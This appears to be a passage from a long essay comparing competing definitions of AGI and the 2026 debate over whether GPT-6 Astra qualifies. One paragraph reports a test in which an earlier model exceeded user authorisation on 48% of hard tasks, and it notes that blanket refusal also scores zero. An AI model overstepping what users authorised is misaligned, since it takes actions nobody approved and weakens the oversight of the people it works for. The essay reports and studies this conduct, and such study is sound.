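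Chollet's defenders can reply that nobody would choose such a machine. The choice matters much less with ordinary programming languages and long solutions. If translating between two languages adds at most 1,000 bits and the solution is a million bits long, the fractions change by only about a thousandth. Bennett also says that both measures equate simplicity with generality. That isn't quite right about Chollet, whose example of the points on a line shows that the simplest rule can fail to generalise.

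The ARC-AGI-3 results support Bennett's general point better than the contrived machine does. A harness does a job similar to *f*₂, and changing it raised the same model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Bennett would describe the software, hardware and environment together, and call one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. This avoids scoring the software separately, but it doesn't rank two systems if each can complete a task that the other can't.

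## The view that no definition of generality is neutral

To rank two systems that can each do something the other can't, somebody has to decide which task matters more. Every repair so far has needed a similar choice, such as a reference machine, a pass mark, a comparison group or a set of games. Some critics conclude that looking for a single definition of AGI is a mistake. Majumdar's reasons are mathematical. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and his co-authors think generality is the wrong goal, and other critics argue that every definition contains political and ethical choices.

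### Generality relative to a mix of tasks

Majumdar thinks that no one-sentence definition of AGI can work. "Solves any problem" is either impossible or empty, as the halting problem showed. "Human-level" doesn't say which humans, which tasks or how much time and equipment. "Can learn anything" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem. He replaces them all with a statement that has blanks to fill in:

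AGI(*A* | *T*, μ, Π, *B*)

This means that agent *A* is an AGI relative to four things:

- *T* is a set of tasks.
- μ gives the probability that each task comes up.
- Π is the score for how well the agent does.
- *B* is a budget, which limits computation, memory, practice, time and the use of tools.

On this view, the unqualified claim "*A* is an AGI" is undefined rather than false. Majumdar calls predictions of when AGI will arrive "category errors" for the same reason, though a forecaster can avoid this objection by specifying the tasks and how they are scored.

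An agent qualifies if it satisfies nine axioms, each with thresholds that somebody sets in advance:

| Axiom | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Do well enough on nearly all tasks drawn from μ |
| Adaptivity | Reach a set standard on a new task after limited practice |
| Transfer | Score higher on new tasks after experience with others from the same mix |
| Compositionality | Usually manage a combination of two tasks if it can do each one |
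| Robustness | Lose little when a task changes slightly, for example in its wording |
| Autonomy | Pursue a broadly described goal without reprogramming |
| Tool use | Score higher with tools than without them |
| Calibration | Give confidence levels that match how often it succeeds |
| Constraint adherence | Rarely break the rules it has to follow |

To prove that the mix of tasks matters, Majumdar compares a case where the agent faces only a task it does well with a case where it faces only a task it does badly. The agent can satisfy breadth in the first case and fail it in the second, so it can't be an AGI in both. That conclusion is right, although nobody would test for generality with a single task.

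A relative definition still excludes the constant rule, whatever the mix of tasks. If the right answer to every task in the mix is "no", a rule that always answers "no" satisfies breadth. But it fails the transfer axiom, because experience never changes its answers, so practice doesn't change its score.

An appendix to the paper offers a weaker transfer axiom, which sets a maximum for the improvement but no minimum. The tool-use axiom would then have to exclude the rule, since tools can't help a program that doesn't use them. Oddly, both axioms would also rule out as an AGI any system that got everything right from the start without tools, because it would have no room to improve.

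### How small a change can undo the claim

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from being an AGI. His proof supports a weaker claim than this one, and his paper is a preprint that may not have been peer reviewed.

The proof takes a task that the agent fails and moves a share η of the probability onto it:

μ′ = (1 − η)μ + η × (the failed task)

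Suppose the breadth axiom lets an agent fail 5% of tasks, and this agent currently fails none. If η is 6%, the agent fails 6% of the new mix and no longer qualifies, but it still satisfies breadth if η is 4%. The theorem requires η to be larger than the tolerated failure rate, so it doesn't follow that an "arbitrarily small" η is always enough to disqualify an agent. It would be enough for an agent that was already failing exactly 5%.

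The theorem about robustness contains a similar slip. Majumdar concludes that an agent isn't robust if a change such as rephrasing harms its performance on any positive share of tasks. But the axiom allows some harm. If the tolerance is 5% and rephrasing harms performance on 1% of tasks, the agent satisfies the axiom. The last step of the proof works only when the tolerance is zero.

He also argues that no finite number of tests can reliably show whether an agent qualifies if the testers know nothing about the mix. His proof compares a mix in which the agent never fails with one in which it fails more than the tolerated share of tasks. Testers could usually tell the two mixes apart. If the agent fails 6% of tasks, the chance that 100 random tasks include no failures is 0.94^100, or about 0.2%. The claim is more plausible near the threshold, since distinguishing a failure rate of 4.99% from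 one of 5.01% would take millions of tests.

His result about transfer is sound, but he draws the wrong lesson from it. An agent practises on *n* tasks, and testers compare its average score on those tasks with its expected score on new ones from the same mix. The expected gap between the two is at most

√(2*I* / *n*)

where *I* measures how much information the finished agent carries about its practice tasks. With 100 tasks, the gap is at most 0.2 if *I* is 2, and at most 0.1 if *I* is 0.5. So the less an agent retains about its particular practice tasks, the better its practice scores predict its performance on new ones. Majumdar says that when *I* is small, gains in practice *can't* reliably show large gains elsewhere, which is nearly the reverse.

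### Whether a program could certify an AGI

The paper's most ambitious claim is that no program can correctly decide which agents are AGIs. The argument has four steps:

1. Whether an agent satisfies the axioms depends only on what it does, not on how its code is written.
2. Some agents satisfy them and some don't.
3. By Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953, no program can decide a property of this kind correctly for every program.
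4. So no program can certify AGI correctly in every case, and that includes an AGI examining itself or a successor it has designed.

Majumdar infers that it makes no sense to plan for an AI that improves itself by checking, at each stage, that the new version is still an AGI.

The difficulty is in step 3. Rice's theorem is about programs in general, including those that run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) points out that the theorem is false for primitive recursive functions, a large class whose programs always finish. For example, we can find out whether such a program answers "no" to a particular question by running it. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) works out which properties a program can decide for this class and some similar ones. If Majumdar's *T*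 is finite, and the probabilities and scores are exactly known, a checker could settle the question by running the agent on every task and stopping it whenever it reached its budget, though this might take longer than the age of the universe.

Undecidability can return when there are infinitely many inputs. The 2016 paper shows that no program can always tell whether a primitive recursive function is constant, meaning that it gives the same output for every input. Finding two different outputs proves that the function isn't constant, but if every output checked so far is the same, the search may never settle the question. Majumdar's conclusion might therefore hold for some infinite sets of tasks, but he would need a different proof.

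Even then, Rice's theorem wouldn't make every individual case undecidable, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions. A one-line program that prints "no", for example, clearly gives the same output for every input. Similarly, a self-improving system could use a checker that sometimes returned "don't know", and adopt only the successors that the checker approved.

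### Whether humans are general

LeCun, Judah Goldfeder and two colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that other researchers reason in a circle, defining generality by what humans can do and then holding up humans as the model of it. They say evolution made us good at what we needed to survive. We find walking easy and chess hard, although chess is much easier than walking for a computer. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary programs beat him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Some animals navigate by echo, which we do badly if at all.

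We don't notice these limits because the problems we can't solve are hard for us to imagine. On a webcast quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), LeCun said that we are general only "in all of the problems that we can imagine".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called Yann LeCun's rejection of general intelligence "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis thinks that LeCun has confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that real brains lack enough of all three, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems in practice.

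That answer rebuts a claim of universality, but most people who call humans general mean something weaker. A hospital can likewise be called general without treating every disease.

The paper also argues that specialists will beat generalists, because a system that divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share. When a program learns customs declarations from 50 forms because it has already mastered tax returns, some of the energy used to learn tax returns has helped with both tasks. The paper accepts that related tasks can help each other in this way, and adds that competing tasks can make a system worse at both.

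### Speed of adaptation

LeCun and his co-authors propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure SAI by how fast a system learns new skills. The constant rule doesn't qualify because it never adapts.

This proposal mostly restates the requirement that systems reuse what they have learned. A learner that started from nothing each time would be slow, so the paper recommends learning "generic knowledge" from unlabelled data and building models of the world that help with unfamiliar tasks. LeCun makes the connection himself in a post described in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, where he says that systems show intelligence by solving new problems without prior training.

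The proposal gives up the idea that one finished system should do everything. The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. Two specialists could still come from the same learner and share most of what it has learned. In Chollet's terms, the specialists would be skill programs, and only the learner would be general. LeCun and his co-authors say their definition is closest to Chollet's, although they object to calling it general and to using humans as the benchmark.

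They also leave out Chollet's corrections for built-in knowledge and experience, and speed is hard to interpret without them. A program with the solution to customs declarations built in needs no time to learn them. Which learner is faster can also depend on the unit, as with actions and money in ARC-AGI-3. A program that masters a game in an hour by playing a million simulated matches is faster than a person who needs 100 matches over a month if speed is measured in hours, but slower if it is measured in matches.

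Measuring speed also requires choosing which tasks to include. The paper limits SAI to tasks with "utility" but leaves others to define that word, on the grounds that its arguments don't depend on the definition. But the definition can change how actual systems rank, so a claim that one system has more SAI than another requires something like Majumdar's *T*, μ, Π and *B*.

### Values in a definition

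Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) treat deciding what is useful as the central problem in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They argue that intelligence, like "healthy", is a "thick" concept, one that both describes something and evaluates it. A thin concept, such as "good", evaluates something without describing it in much detail. *Is reflection like soap*, a review of research on medical education, adds that the thicker a concept is, the more it depends on the practices of a particular group.

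If "intelligent" is partly praise, anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities deserve it. OpenAI's definition counts economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, which favours a lawyer's skills over a plumber's. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, they treated arithmetic and factual accuracy, which the models were bad at, as less important. Most tests also assess one system at a time, although a research group or a company can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone.

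Blili-Hamelin and co-authors don't regard such choices as a flaw, because people with different values can reasonably make different ones. They object when authors present the choices as purely technical. Morris and colleagues, for instance, wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. But the best scale for assessing risks may not be the best one for measuring progress, and people disagree about which risks are worst.

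Some hidden choices don't seem political. A mathematician could reverse a ranking on Legg and Hutter's measure by changing the reference machine, without having any opinion about what society needs. *Unsocial Intelligence* makes a better argument against that measure when it objects that the measure treats intelligence purely as a means to an end. A machine that turned the whole world into paperclips could score very well if paperclips were its goal. On another conception, intelligence includes working out which goals are worth pursuing, and a machine with that ability might refuse to do that. The choice between these conceptions affects what people try to build. The second has the same drawback as Smith's standard for judgment, because it may exclude ruthless machines however capable they are.

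### Who decides which judgments are sound

The same argument applies to any definition that requires sound judgment. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the constant rule missed all 10 necessary operations, while the trainee doctor missed 2 and recommended 28 unnecessary ones. Suppose each unnecessary operation costs 1 penalty point, and each missed one costs *w* points. The rule then gets 10*w* points and the trainee gets 2*w* + 28:

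| *w* | Always "no" | Trainee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 34 |
| 5 | 50 | 38 |

The trainee does better only if *w* is more than 3.5. An insurer who pays for the operations might choose 3, and a patient who fears an undetected illness might choose 5. They can learn from medical evidence what happens to people who miss the operation, but not how much worse that is than unnecessary surgery.

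Most of the people who now make such choices about AGI are technical experts. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues that the people whom AI will affect should take part too, and that publishing the choices isn't enough, because outsiders often can't tell what difference an obscure one makes. It cites a study of the UN's climate panel that found that 89% of government reviews of a summary for policymakers came from developed countries. It suggests methods such as citizens' assemblies, rather than a referendum on every detail. An assembly of patients could hear from surgeons and then choose *w*.

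Different assemblies might choose different numbers, and a majority might choose one that serves a minority badly. Participation can make a choice more legitimate without making it correct. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would probably accept that assemblies will differ, since they want several competing visions of machine intelligence.

### Using a disputed word precisely

A term can depend on values and still have a precise use. Once everyone knows that *w* is 5, arithmetic gives the trainee a lead of 50 to 38, and the insurer has to agree. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fairness, which has several incompatible mathematical definitions. Researchers can still check whether a system meets one of them.

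People can also agree on a definition and then use it. *The Value of Researcher Reflexivity in the Coproduction of Public Policy* describes how researchers, the British anti-poverty charity Turn2us and people who had experienced financial hardship together developed a theory of "thriving" that now informs the charity's internal processes and campaigns. Agreeing on a definition of AGI would be harder, because one charity can adopt a definition for itself, while companies, governments and forecasters all use the term "AGI" and want different things from it.

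The 2025 paper concludes, more drastically, that researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's main goal and pursue a variety of specific goals instead. It lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of inputs and success on data the system hasn't seen. But a researcher who states which meaning she is using, which tasks she will test and how she will score them has already made her goal specific, even if she calls it AGI.

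People who disagree about values can also agree on a good deal. A doctor who picked exactly the 10 patients who needed the operation would get 0 penalty points for any value of *w*, so even an insurer who ranks the constant rule above the trainee should prefer that doctor to both.

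## Where the positions disagree, tested on six systems

People with different values can also agree about three of the six test systems, since most would exclude the constant rule and the thermostat and include the adult with poor judgment. The table applies each requirement separately. "In" means the system meets the requirement, and "out" means it doesn't.

| System | Graded results | Sound judgment | Human thresholds | Learned foundations | Reuse of learning |
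|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that always answers "no" | Undecided | Out | Out | Undecided | Out |
| Thermostat with converter | Undecided | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Table of expert replies | Undecided | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Language model with fixed weights | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | In | Undecided |
| Beginner that improves | Undecided | Out | Out | In | In |
| Adult with poor judgment | Undecided | Out | Out | In | In |

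Sound judgment here means usually deciding as well as an expert would. The human thresholds are a full score from Hendrycks and colleagues or the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues. The beginner in the table is also assumed to carry over what it learns, so after a hundred contracts it needs fewer examples to learn to read a lease.

The first column is undecided for all six systems because Legg and Hutter's measure sets no passing score, and choosing a different reference machine can change how the systems rank.

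The constant rule has learned foundations if a program arrived at it through experience, but not if a programmer typed it in.

The table of expert replies fails the human thresholds, even though experts wrote its answers, because it can't store a new memory or learn a new skill. Both standards include such abilities. The woman who trusts swindlers also fails the thresholds, as nearly everyone would.

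Only the last column has the expected verdict for all three uncontroversial systems. The beginner and the woman have identical rows, so no combination of these five requirements can distinguish them.

### Combining the requirements

If we require both learned foundations and reuse, the beginner and the woman qualify, but the table of replies does not. If we also require sound judgment, the beginner and the woman are excluded again. Only the language model might then still qualify, which is an odd result for a definition modelled on human beings.

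A definition that requires fast learning and good planning at the same time may also exclude young children. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that different mental abilities can be in tension, and that young children learn quickly and flexibly but aren't great long-term planners.

It doesn't help to require either sound judgment or the ability to learn and reuse what is learned, rather than both, because the table of replies then qualifies again.

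A better solution is to change when the decisions must be good. Majumdar's adaptivity axiom, for example, requires a system to reach a set standard on a new task after limited practice. Suppose the standard is winning half of its games, and the beginner wins none of its first 100, 35% after 1,000 games of practice and 60% after 5,000. The beginner qualifies if the definition allows 5,000 practice games, but not if it allows only 1,000.

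The woman can also qualify if the definition requires competence at most tasks rather than all of them. She hasn't learned about swindlers despite having had years to do so, but she has presumably learned to cook, read a timetable and do her job. The constant rule still fails most tasks, however long it practises. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the standard and the amount of practice.

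### The claims about Astra

The language model's row was publicly disputed in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended his briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

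Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips and was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive.

The claim could be true whatever the motive for making it, but it was hard to check. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. We can only guess which requirement Brockman had in mind. Information Age reports that he emphasized Astra's ability to operate a user's computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. This suggests he was judging Astra by useful results across many tasks, a standard like the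 one in OpenAI's charter.

ARC Prize, which had tested Astra, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra learned ARC Prize's games efficiently, but those games don't cover every skill a human can acquire. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop concluded that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. His verdict depends on whether a system learns efficiently and reuses what it learns across a wide enough range of tasks.

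Marcus's first reaction to Astra was more favourable than his reply to Huang might suggest. The Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces it in full. Marcus called Astra impressive but stressed that his view was very tentative. He thought "THE key question" was how robust its abilities were, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. His verdict depends on whether Astra has sound judgment, which here means reliability outside tests.

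Both sides also have to be careful about which system they are discussing. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society observes that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily Astra's. Crediting Astra with all of them would be like crediting one program with everything in MIRI's "Kludge AI".

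### How good the decisions must be

Academics had begun a version of this dispute before Astra existed. Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that language models were already AGI. This is not the Chen who defines intelligence in terms of prediction. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their standard as breadth across many domains and strong performance within them.

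They set out three tiers of evidence. The first includes adequate conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They thought that the best models had reached the first two, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because few humans reach it. They also didn't think inventing facts disqualified a model, since people have false memories and biases. They therefore set the threshold by what we expect of an individual person.

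Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high test scores are weak evidence of flexible performance elsewhere. They require reliability, generalisation to new situations and goals that a system pursues by itself. None of the five columns includes the last requirement. The San Diego group rejects it, comparing language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which would be intelligent even if it only gave accurate answers when asked. Some of the reply's criticisms, such as models' difficulty with long tasks, concern systems older than Astra.

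Marcus also has a more concrete standard, agreed with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage in December 2024. Completing at least eight of its ten tasks would be strong evidence that a system is general. According to a comment in the Physics Forums thread, ordinary adults might manage four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Two need expert abilities, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. Those four are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, producing Nobel-quality science, and translating any mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

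The first two groups contain only six tasks, so a system needs at least two of the last four to reach eight. Almost no human could do that, so failing would not show that a system lacked general intelligence.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His test also uses a human threshold, but applies it to every ability, so a system fails if it falls short on any one.

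On its launch page, OpenAI told customers that they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment", using the word in its ordinary sense. In one of its tests, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks that might lead them to exceed what the user had authorised. An earlier model, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. That result matters a great deal for safety, but a rule that always answers "no" would also score 0%. To demonstrate judgment, a system would also have to do the work it could properly do within its limits.

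### Whether slow learners are less intelligent

The San Diego group also rejects ARC Prize's standard of learning efficiency. Critics had objected that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. In a passage quoted by a commenter under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the group replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year.

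That is true of their chess, but if both took up Go the next day, most people would expect the faster learner to be ahead after a month. Two people can have equal skill after unequal practice, which is why Chollet wanted to measure something other than skill.

Joscha Bach, an AI researcher who was involved in the early AGI movement, agrees with Chollet on this. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn much better (quoted by Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*). Bach's standard also changes ARC Prize's comparison with people, because Astra's best run cost hundreds of dollars a game, while the foundation estimates that powering a player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

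### The same answers from different processes

Another disagreement is about whether a system's workings or history matter if its answers are good enough. The San Diego group points out that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and thinks we should treat machines the same way.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, raises Block's objection that a big enough table could pass any typed test. He also thinks that good answers from a person are better evidence of intelligence than the same answers from a computer that engineers built to produce them. Similarly, a shopper can usually tell real fruit by looking at it, but if she learns that many people have been making convincing imitations, a glance is no longer enough.

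This makes a system's history useful even to someone who doesn't accept Block's conclusion. Someone who defines AGI purely by behaviour can still want to know how a system was trained, because that helps predict how it will answer questions nobody has asked yet. The Perl program that passed IQ tests is a good example.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors offer evidence that language models and people reach judgments by different processes. In a comparison by Loru and colleagues (2025), both rated the reliability of news sources and often gave the same ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld a verdict, while the models tended to give a confident rating anyway. In this respect the models were a little like the rule that always answers "no", which never withholds a verdict.

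However, researchers detected this difference by looking at more of the models' behaviour, including their confidence. This is a reason to use better tests of behaviour, but it leaves open whether a hidden difference would matter if no test could ever reveal it.

### Degree or membership

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not share Brockman's interest in announcing an era. Before Brockman's remarks, he had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here. Information Age reports that he preferred to talk about a "continuous ramp". On that view, progress is a matter of degree, and there is no exact point at which a system such as Astra becomes an AGI.

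The San Diego group accepts that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but thinks we can still recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. This is a sensible way to use a vague word, as people do with "tall" and "bald", but it is less helpful when people disagree about whether a system is a clear case.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, told Musser that generality and level are independent. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but "barely articulate". Systems could then all be general intelligences and still differ in how good they are.

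But the two can't be entirely independent, or the constant rule would count as general at the lowest possible level. The early models were better candidates because their replies, however bad, were related to what people asked.

Some later verdicts also combine a class with a degree. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and work, judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, One Useful Thing). He called the model "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His verdict uses a human threshold, and "jagged" indicates the weaknesses that an average would hide.

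### Who moved the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the definition to suit its conclusion. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that companies and some academics have weakened that definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that critics have raised the standard towards superintelligence. Musser finds that both have happened. Researchers used to redefine the boundary after each advance to keep machines on the other side of it, and now companies are trying to remove it.

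Dates can settle some of these accusations. Forrester, which sells research and advice to businesses, complains that Marcus helped to write *A Definition of AGI* and then shifted to the ten tasks. But the tasks date from 2024 and the definition from 2025. It is fair to criticise Marcus for choosing the harder of two standards he had endorsed, but he didn't invent it in response to Astra. ARC Prize had also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

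Forrester wrote its own criteria in August 2025 and says that Astra meets them. Its definition covers software that pursues goals "across domains" by learning, collaborating and building tools. But the first of its four stages, "competent AGI", only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, so a system could reach that stage without being general.

Participants in an online forum had a similar argument about earlier models. One claimed that people in 2010 would have recognised language-model agents as AGI, and that the definition had changed once such agents existed. This participant's standard was breadth and fluent reasoning. By AGI, they had meant something that could, like a human, play chess, talk about playing chess, get bored and change the subject.

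Another participant replied that in 2010 there had been no agreed meaning that could be tested. Goertzel and Pennachin had written in their 2007 book that "general intelligence" wasn't a fully well-defined term. Legg and Hutter had proposed a basis for a test, but not the test itself. The closest thing to a definition that could be proved wrong was a system able to learn any job a human can do, much as Nilsson had proposed. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, had not met that definition.

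The reply is persuasive, but it also weakens the accusation that companies have lowered the standard. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors see "no evidence that the original standards have been met", but two of their main sources for those standards, Legg and Hutter's measure and Goertzel's account, don't specify how much competence is enough.

People can also change definitions within a single argument. According to *Daily Nous*, the San Diego group starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics say some of these tasks require a body, the group accuses them of bias towards humans. Daniel Story, a commenter there, replies that the original definition was already based on humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the same article, objects that the article moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same thing, and suggests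 that the real problem may be the question itself.

### What evidence could settle

Experiments could settle some of the disagreements about Astra and its successors, especially those about learning. Demis Hassabis has named continuous learning and memory among the problems to solve before AGI, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Forrester thinks AGI has arrived but agrees that with Astra "the learning dies with the run".

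Testers could measure both retention and transfer by comparing two identical copies of a system:

1. Teach one copy an invented filing system and leave the other alone.
2. A week later, start a new session with each copy and ask it to file the same 100 documents. The difference between their scores measures retention.
3. Train one copy to fill in tax returns, then count how many practice forms each copy needs to master customs declarations. The difference measures transfer.

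If the weights are fixed and nothing else carries over between sessions, the two copies will do equally well apart from chance, so both retention and transfer will be zero. If the taught copy can keep notes, it may do better. The testers would then have to say whether the notes are part of the system, as with the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3.

Testers could also explore Marcus's question about robustness by slightly changing familiar tasks, and test Walsh's prediction by giving Astra tasks that eight-year-olds can do. Further testing on ARC-AGI-3 would add little, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% in ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026.

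Other disagreements can't be settled by experiment. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that "smarter than humans" leaves open which humans, at what, and with which tools. Experiments can't determine which of these to choose. Testing the answers of Block's table also couldn't show whether it would be intelligent, because everyone already agrees on what it would answer.

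Even a clear experimental result might not change what people call a system. Suppose the copy trained on tax returns needed as many customs forms to learn from as the untrained one, but both eventually filled them in as well as an expert. ARC Prize would have good reason not to call the trained copy AGI. The San Diego group could still call it AGI, because they don't count slow learning against a system.
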